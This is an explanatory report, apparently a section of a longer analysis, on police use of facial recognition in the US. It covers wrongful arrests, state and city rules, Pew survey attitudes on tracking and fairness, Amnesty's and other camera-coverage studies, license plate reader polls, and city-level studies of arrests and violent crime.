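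Such policies have two gaps. First, a lineup can count as the extra evidence. Detroit's settlement tries to prevent this, and Indiana has restricted it by state law. Second, the search may happen outside the police department. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran the search. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face. A rule about how officers run searches would not have covered either match, but a rule about the evidence needed for an arrest could.

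Some states regulate the search itself. Montana and Utah require a warrant, while Maryland limits searches to certain serious crimes and requires police to tell the defense when they have used facial recognition. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using it. A New Jersey bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants has passed a committee.

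In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit against a Kentucky detective go ahead and refused, for now, to give the detective immunity. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." The detective denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and it leaves open how much corroboration is enough.

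### Have false arrests increased?

Fifteen wrongful arrests in about seven years is a small number compared with how often police use facial recognition. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests resulting from it in their first five years of using it. Even if all 15 known cases had been among those arrests, they would be about 0.5% of the total. A New York police spokesman disputes that the department has made any false arrests based on matches.

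But the count of 15 includes only discovered mistakes. Someone wrongly arrested may never learn that facial recognition was involved. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation, police often did not disclose its use to defendants. Sometimes even the arresting department may not know. In two of the three Maryland counties that sought Kimberlee Williams, the bank investigator told police only that she had been "recognized," without mentioning software. Innocent people who plead guilty, or whose cases end without publicity, are unlikely to be counted.

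Even a complete list of false arrests involving facial recognition would not show whether the technology leads police to make more of them, which is what Pew asked people to predict. Witnesses also pick the wrong person from lineups when no software is involved, and a correct match can lead police away from an innocent suspect. To find the net effect, researchers would need to compare wrongful arrests in similar investigations with and without facial recognition. They would also need to know how many additional arrests the technology leads to, since police could be wrong in a smaller share of arrests and still arrest more innocent people.

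## Surveillance and fairness: what people expected and what has been found

Most of Pew's respondents expected widespread use of facial recognition to bring more surveillance. *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good*, the policing chapter of Pew Research Center's survey report, shows that 69% said police would definitely or probably be able to track everyone's location at all times, and 66% said police would monitor Black and Hispanic neighborhoods much more often than others. Fewer respondents, 53%, expected more false arrests.

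### Expecting to be tracked

Many people who expected tracking supported police use anyway. Since 69% expected it and 46% called police use a good idea, some people must have held both views:

69% + 46% − 100% = 15%

At least 15% of adults, or about a third of those who called police use of facial recognition a good idea, also thought police would be able to track everyone. The true share is probably higher, because 15% is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

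A person can hold these views consistently. The question was about what police would be able to do, and someone can expect police to have this power but trust them to use it only on suspects. Others may feel they have little privacy left to lose. In earlier Pew surveys, most Americans didn't think they could go through daily life without companies or the government collecting data about them.

Pew also asked people to choose between two statements about public spaces. Six in ten said people should assume they are being monitored there, and 39% said people should have a right to privacy. Supporters of police use of facial recognition were more likely to say people should assume they are being monitored (71%) than those who were unsure (57%) or opposed (46%).

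Someone could agree with both statements, though, since "People should assume they are being monitored" can be practical advice from a person who still wants a right to privacy. Nearly half of opponents chose that statement, which suggests that many people meant it this way. The 60% is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans accept being watched.

### How close police are to tracking everyone

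To track everyone's location, police would need cameras almost everywhere and software that scanned every face live. In 2021 even New York was far from having enough cameras. For Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022), volunteers examined Google Street View images of 43,406 intersections and found a camera at 32% of them. Only about 6% had one on a street light, traffic signal or pole, and Amnesty assumed the government owned most of those cameras. The volunteers missed some cameras, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

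Coverage was much denser in some places. According to Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, police cameras covered an entire sample walk between a subway station and Washington Square Park, where people protested in 2020. New York police also have access to an estimated 20,000 public and private video feeds through a system built by Microsoft.

But a camera doesn't identify anyone unless someone runs its pictures through facial recognition software. *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC* (El-Bawab and Alfonseca, 2022) quotes John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, as saying that "the facial recognition tools are not attached to those cameras." Robert Boyce, a former chief of detectives, told El-Bawab and Alfonseca that security footage was often too poor to search with. New York police used facial recognition in at least 22,000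 cases between 2016 and 2019, but the department said these were searches in criminal investigations rather than live scans.

Some other departments do use the technology live. Johnson and Johnson, two researchers at Georgia State University, wrote in early 2025 that Chicago police link body cameras to facial recognition for real-time monitoring. Schwartz's 2026 article describes police access to networks that scan faces constantly. Live scanning gives police considerable power, because it can show them where a particular person is when they pass a connected camera, but it falls well short of tracking everyone at all times.

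### Where people would accept scanning

| Police scan people... | Acceptable to all adults | Acceptable to Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| entering large events such as concerts | 63% | 52% |
| at public protests | 61% | 60% |
| walking down the street | 31% | 26% |

People were about twice as willing to accept live scanning in crowds as on the street. Most (68%) said that scanning people on the street was not acceptable. One dangerous person in a crowd could hurt many others, and people who don't want police to scan them can stay away from a concert, but they can't avoid walking down the street. The answers about places are therefore a better guide to how people feel about constant monitoring than the answers about what people "should assume."

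Majority support for scanning protesters is harder to explain, because a record of who attended a protest is also a record of their political opinions. Amnesty argues that people may stay away from protests if they fear police will identify them. It cites Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist whose apartment New York police surrounded after using facial recognition to target him. Miller said that police didn't scan the demonstrations, and that they ran searches only after an assault on an officer or serious property damage.

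Pew didn't tell respondents whether the protest was peaceful. The survey took place ten months after the attack on the US Capitol, and some respondents may have been thinking of that and others of the protests over George Floyd's death. This could be why White (63%), Black (60%) and Hispanic adults (57%) gave such similar answers. The gaps between them are all small enough that they could be due to chance.

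The separate figures for Black adults come from an article by Emily A. Vogels and Andrew Perrin, which Pew Research Center published in July 2022. They found that Black Americans were broadly critical of policing but had more mixed views of facial recognition. Black adults' answers about protests and about arrests based only on a match were close to everyone else's, but they were more skeptical about false arrests, neighborhoods and fairness. The article used the same November 2021 survey as the original report, so it adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the report's findings.

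Black adults were 11 percentage points less likely than adults as a whole to accept scanning at events, a larger gap than chance would explain. The 5-point difference on street scanning could be due to chance.

### License plate readers as a comparison

The public debate about license plate readers in 2026 gives some idea of how Americans respond when police actually use a tracking technology widely.

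In September 2026, Navigator Research found that opponents of police use of Flock's cameras outnumbered supporters by 23 points, with 17% unsure, which implies about 53% opposed and 30% in favor. Respondents' top concerns included the collection of information about people not suspected of any crime and the government's ability to track where people go every day, each chosen by about a third.

Global Strategy Group, a Democratic polling firm, ran the Navigator poll among 1,000 registered voters. Some of its wording favored opponents. The firm set an argument about safety against the statement that fighting crime "should not require putting everyone under constant surveillance," and 55% agreed with that statement. Few people would want everyone under constant surveillance, so this result is weak evidence of what respondents thought about the cameras themselves.

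The question about support also named Flock while the misuse of its cameras was in the news. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that at least three officers had been arrested and a fourth fired after a USA Today investigation. It also reports a survey in which 47% opposed the cameras, which is less than a majority, although the article says "most Americans" were opposed.

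In the survey that Police1, a news site for police officers, covered the same month, 54% of respondents opposed the readers and nearly 60% favored keeping existing programs, so at least 13% or so must have held both views. They may think their own police use the readers properly, or they may want stricter rules rather than removal. The wording of the choices also matters, because "keeping" a program presents it as the status quo, which people are often reluctant to give up.

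Support for plate readers in Navigator's poll was close to the 31% in Pew's survey who accepted face scanning on the street. The questions were too different for this similarity to mean much by itself. But both technologies check everyone who passes, and both were much less popular than police use of facial recognition in general. People who supported "widespread use" in 2021 may have been thinking mainly of searches for suspects.

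### Which neighborhoods police watch

In Pew's survey, 48% of Black adults said police would definitely do extra monitoring of Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, compared with 37% of Hispanic adults and 18% of White adults. The 30-point gap between Black and White adults was the widest racial gap Pew reported in the chapter. The 11-point gap between Black and Hispanic adults is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

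Amnesty's New York study offers some evidence on this expectation. More than 7,000 volunteers took part, and three of them counted the cameras at each intersection. Amnesty used the middle count. It had no list of who owned the cameras, so it treated those on street lights, traffic signals and poles as public. It assumed that each camera could see about 120 meters, then calculated public camera coverage per 1,000 residents for each census tract, a small area used for population statistics.

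The analysis divided tracts into those with high and low coverage, using a cutoff near the median. It then estimated how the chance of high coverage changed with the share of Black and Hispanic residents, leaving people of other races out of the calculation. For Queens the equation was:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.13 + 0.70 × share

Here p is the chance of high coverage. With a share of 0, p is 47%. With a share of 1, meaning no White residents, it is 64%. The same calculation for each borough, using Amnesty's coefficients, gives these results:

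| Borough | Chance of high coverage with no Black or Hispanic residents | Chance with no White residents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 17% | 42% | 0.053 |
| Brooklyn | 36% | 48% | 0.027 |
| Manhattan | 58% | 19% | under 0.001 |
| Queens | 47% | 64% | 0.015 |
| Staten Island | 42% | 79% | 0.082 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Few tracts are at either extreme, so the percentages indicate only the direction and rough size of each relationship.

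Camera coverage rose with the share of Black and Hispanic residents in four boroughs, but the relationship was clear only in Brooklyn and Queens. The Bronx result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did Brooklyn's after adjusting for income. In Manhattan the relationship was strong but ran the other way. Amnesty suggests this is because so many people travel into Manhattan, where police may place cameras according to how many people pass through rather than how many live there. Its campaign page mentions the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens but not the reversal in Manhattan. Amnesty was campaigning for a ban on the technology, but it published its data and code so others could check the work.

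Amnesty also found that areas with more camera coverage had more stop-and-frisk incidents, in which officers stop people they consider suspicious and may search them. But it measured both per resident, so a business district with few residents and many visitors would tend to have high figures for both, even if the cameras had no effect on whom police stopped.

By contrast, Dahir, Sheng and colleagues found that neighborhoods with more Black residents had fewer cameras than comparable neighborhoods, after accounting for crime, income, zoning and other differences. Racially mixed neighborhoods had the most cameras, and cameras increased especially where White residents had moved into mostly non-White areas. Their study, *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, used software to look for cameras in 100,000 street images from each city, including New York, and people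 then checked the detections. The method built on *Surveilling Surveillance* (Sheng, Yao and Goel, 2021).

Dahir and colleagues suggest that White newcomers use cameras to monitor their neighbors, but they couldn't tell who owned the cameras or whether the cameras worked. Ownership also helps explain why their results differ from Amnesty's. Amnesty compared only cameras it thought were public, whereas Dahir and colleagues included those on buildings. In New York, 87% of the cameras Amnesty's volunteers found were on buildings, and most of those were probably private. So police could be placing more cameras in Black neighborhoods even if those neighborhoods have fewer cameras overall.

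Pew asked how police would use facial recognition, which neither study measured. Records of police searches would be better evidence, but few are public. In Detroit, all nine searches in 2025 were for Black males, according to Biometric Update. Nine searches in a mostly Black city are too few to reveal a pattern, and police looking for a suspect in a particular crime are not necessarily monitoring a neighborhood. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is a clearer example. It used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the customers it wrongly flagged were disproportionately in non-White neighborhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

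### Would policing become fairer?

More people expected widespread use of facial recognition to make policing fairer (34%) than less fair (25%), but the largest group, 40%, expected no difference. Since 66% expected extra monitoring of Black and Hispanic neighborhoods, at least 41% of adults expected the extra monitoring but did not say policing would become less fair. Some may have thought crime justified the monitoring. Miller made a similar argument in New York, saying that the victims of violent crime there were "overwhelmingly" people of color and wanted police to act. Others may have thought police already watched these neighborhoods more closely, so nothing would change.

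Among Black adults, 22% expected facial recognition to make policing fairer, compared with 36% of White adults and 40% of Hispanic adults. Both gaps are far larger than chance would explain. Another 29% of Black adults expected policing to become less fair, and 47% expected no difference. The sample was too small to establish that Black adults in general were more likely to expect less fair policing than fairer policing.

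Some people might answer "no difference" because they think policing is already fair, and others because they think it is unfair and new software won't fix that. Given how critical Black Americans are of policing in general, the 47% who gave this answer in Pew Research Center's survey probably include many who hold the second view.

Among people who called police use of facial recognition a good idea, 58% expected policing to become more fair, compared with 10% of those who called it a bad idea. About four in five of those who expected fairer policing were supporters. These supporters may have favored police use because they expected it to be fairer, perhaps by replacing officers' hunches with a consistent procedure. Or they may have already liked the technology and assumed its effects would be good. Pew didn't define "fair" or ask people for their reasons.

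### Comparing arrests between cities

Two studies have compared arrests in cities where police had facial recognition and cities where they did not. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,136 US cities in 2016. It found larger racial disparities where police used the technology, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for White people. Most of the difference came from arrests of adults.

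Cities that adopt facial recognition may differ from other cities in many ways, such as size or crime rate. Johnson and colleagues therefore used data on each city to estimate how likely its police were to use the technology, and used these estimates to make the two groups more comparable. They combined this with a model of arrest rates. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. But neither model can correct for something missing from the data, such as a police chief who favors both new technology and aggressive patrols.

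The data also covered only one year, so they can't show whether the disparities existed before police adopted the technology. The lower White arrest rates are a reason for caution, because face searches could plausibly lead to more arrests of Black people, but it is less obvious why they would lead to fewer of White people. Police may have shifted their attention from one group to the other, or the cities may have differed from the start.

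*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) addresses the timing problem by following 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It compares changes in crime and arrests after cities adopted facial recognition with changes in other cities over the same period. If homicides fell by 10% in cities that had adopted it and by 4% in the others, the estimated effect of the technology would be a 6-point reduction. Differences between cities that stay constant don't affect the estimate.

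With this method, facial recognition was associated with less homicide and other serious violence, and with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses. If that is right, the 57% of Pew's respondents who expected no change in crime were too pessimistic. But the result depends on the assumption that the cities would otherwise have followed similar trends. A department that bought facial recognition may have also bought cameras or hired more analysts at about the same time, which could have reduced violence too.

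The two studies could both be right. The 2025 result on disparities covers violent offenses, while the 2022 study covers a broader range of arrests, so disparities could have grown in arrests for drugs or minor offenses. The 2025 study's design is better suited to establishing cause and effect. Both studies compare cities by whether police had the technology, which puts a department that ran a few searches a year in the same category as one that ran thousands.

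Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson, who co-wrote the 2022 study, argue in a Washington Post opinion piece that facial recognition "saves lives" when police use it responsibly and that the problem is how they use it. They don't conclude from the study that police should give it up. Arrest rates alone don't show whether police use it fairly. A rise in arrests of Black people could mean that police were solving more crimes against Black victims, or that they were arresting more people over trivial offenses or by mistake. To tell which, researchers would need records of individual searches, including the crime, the evidence police found afterward and the outcome of the case.
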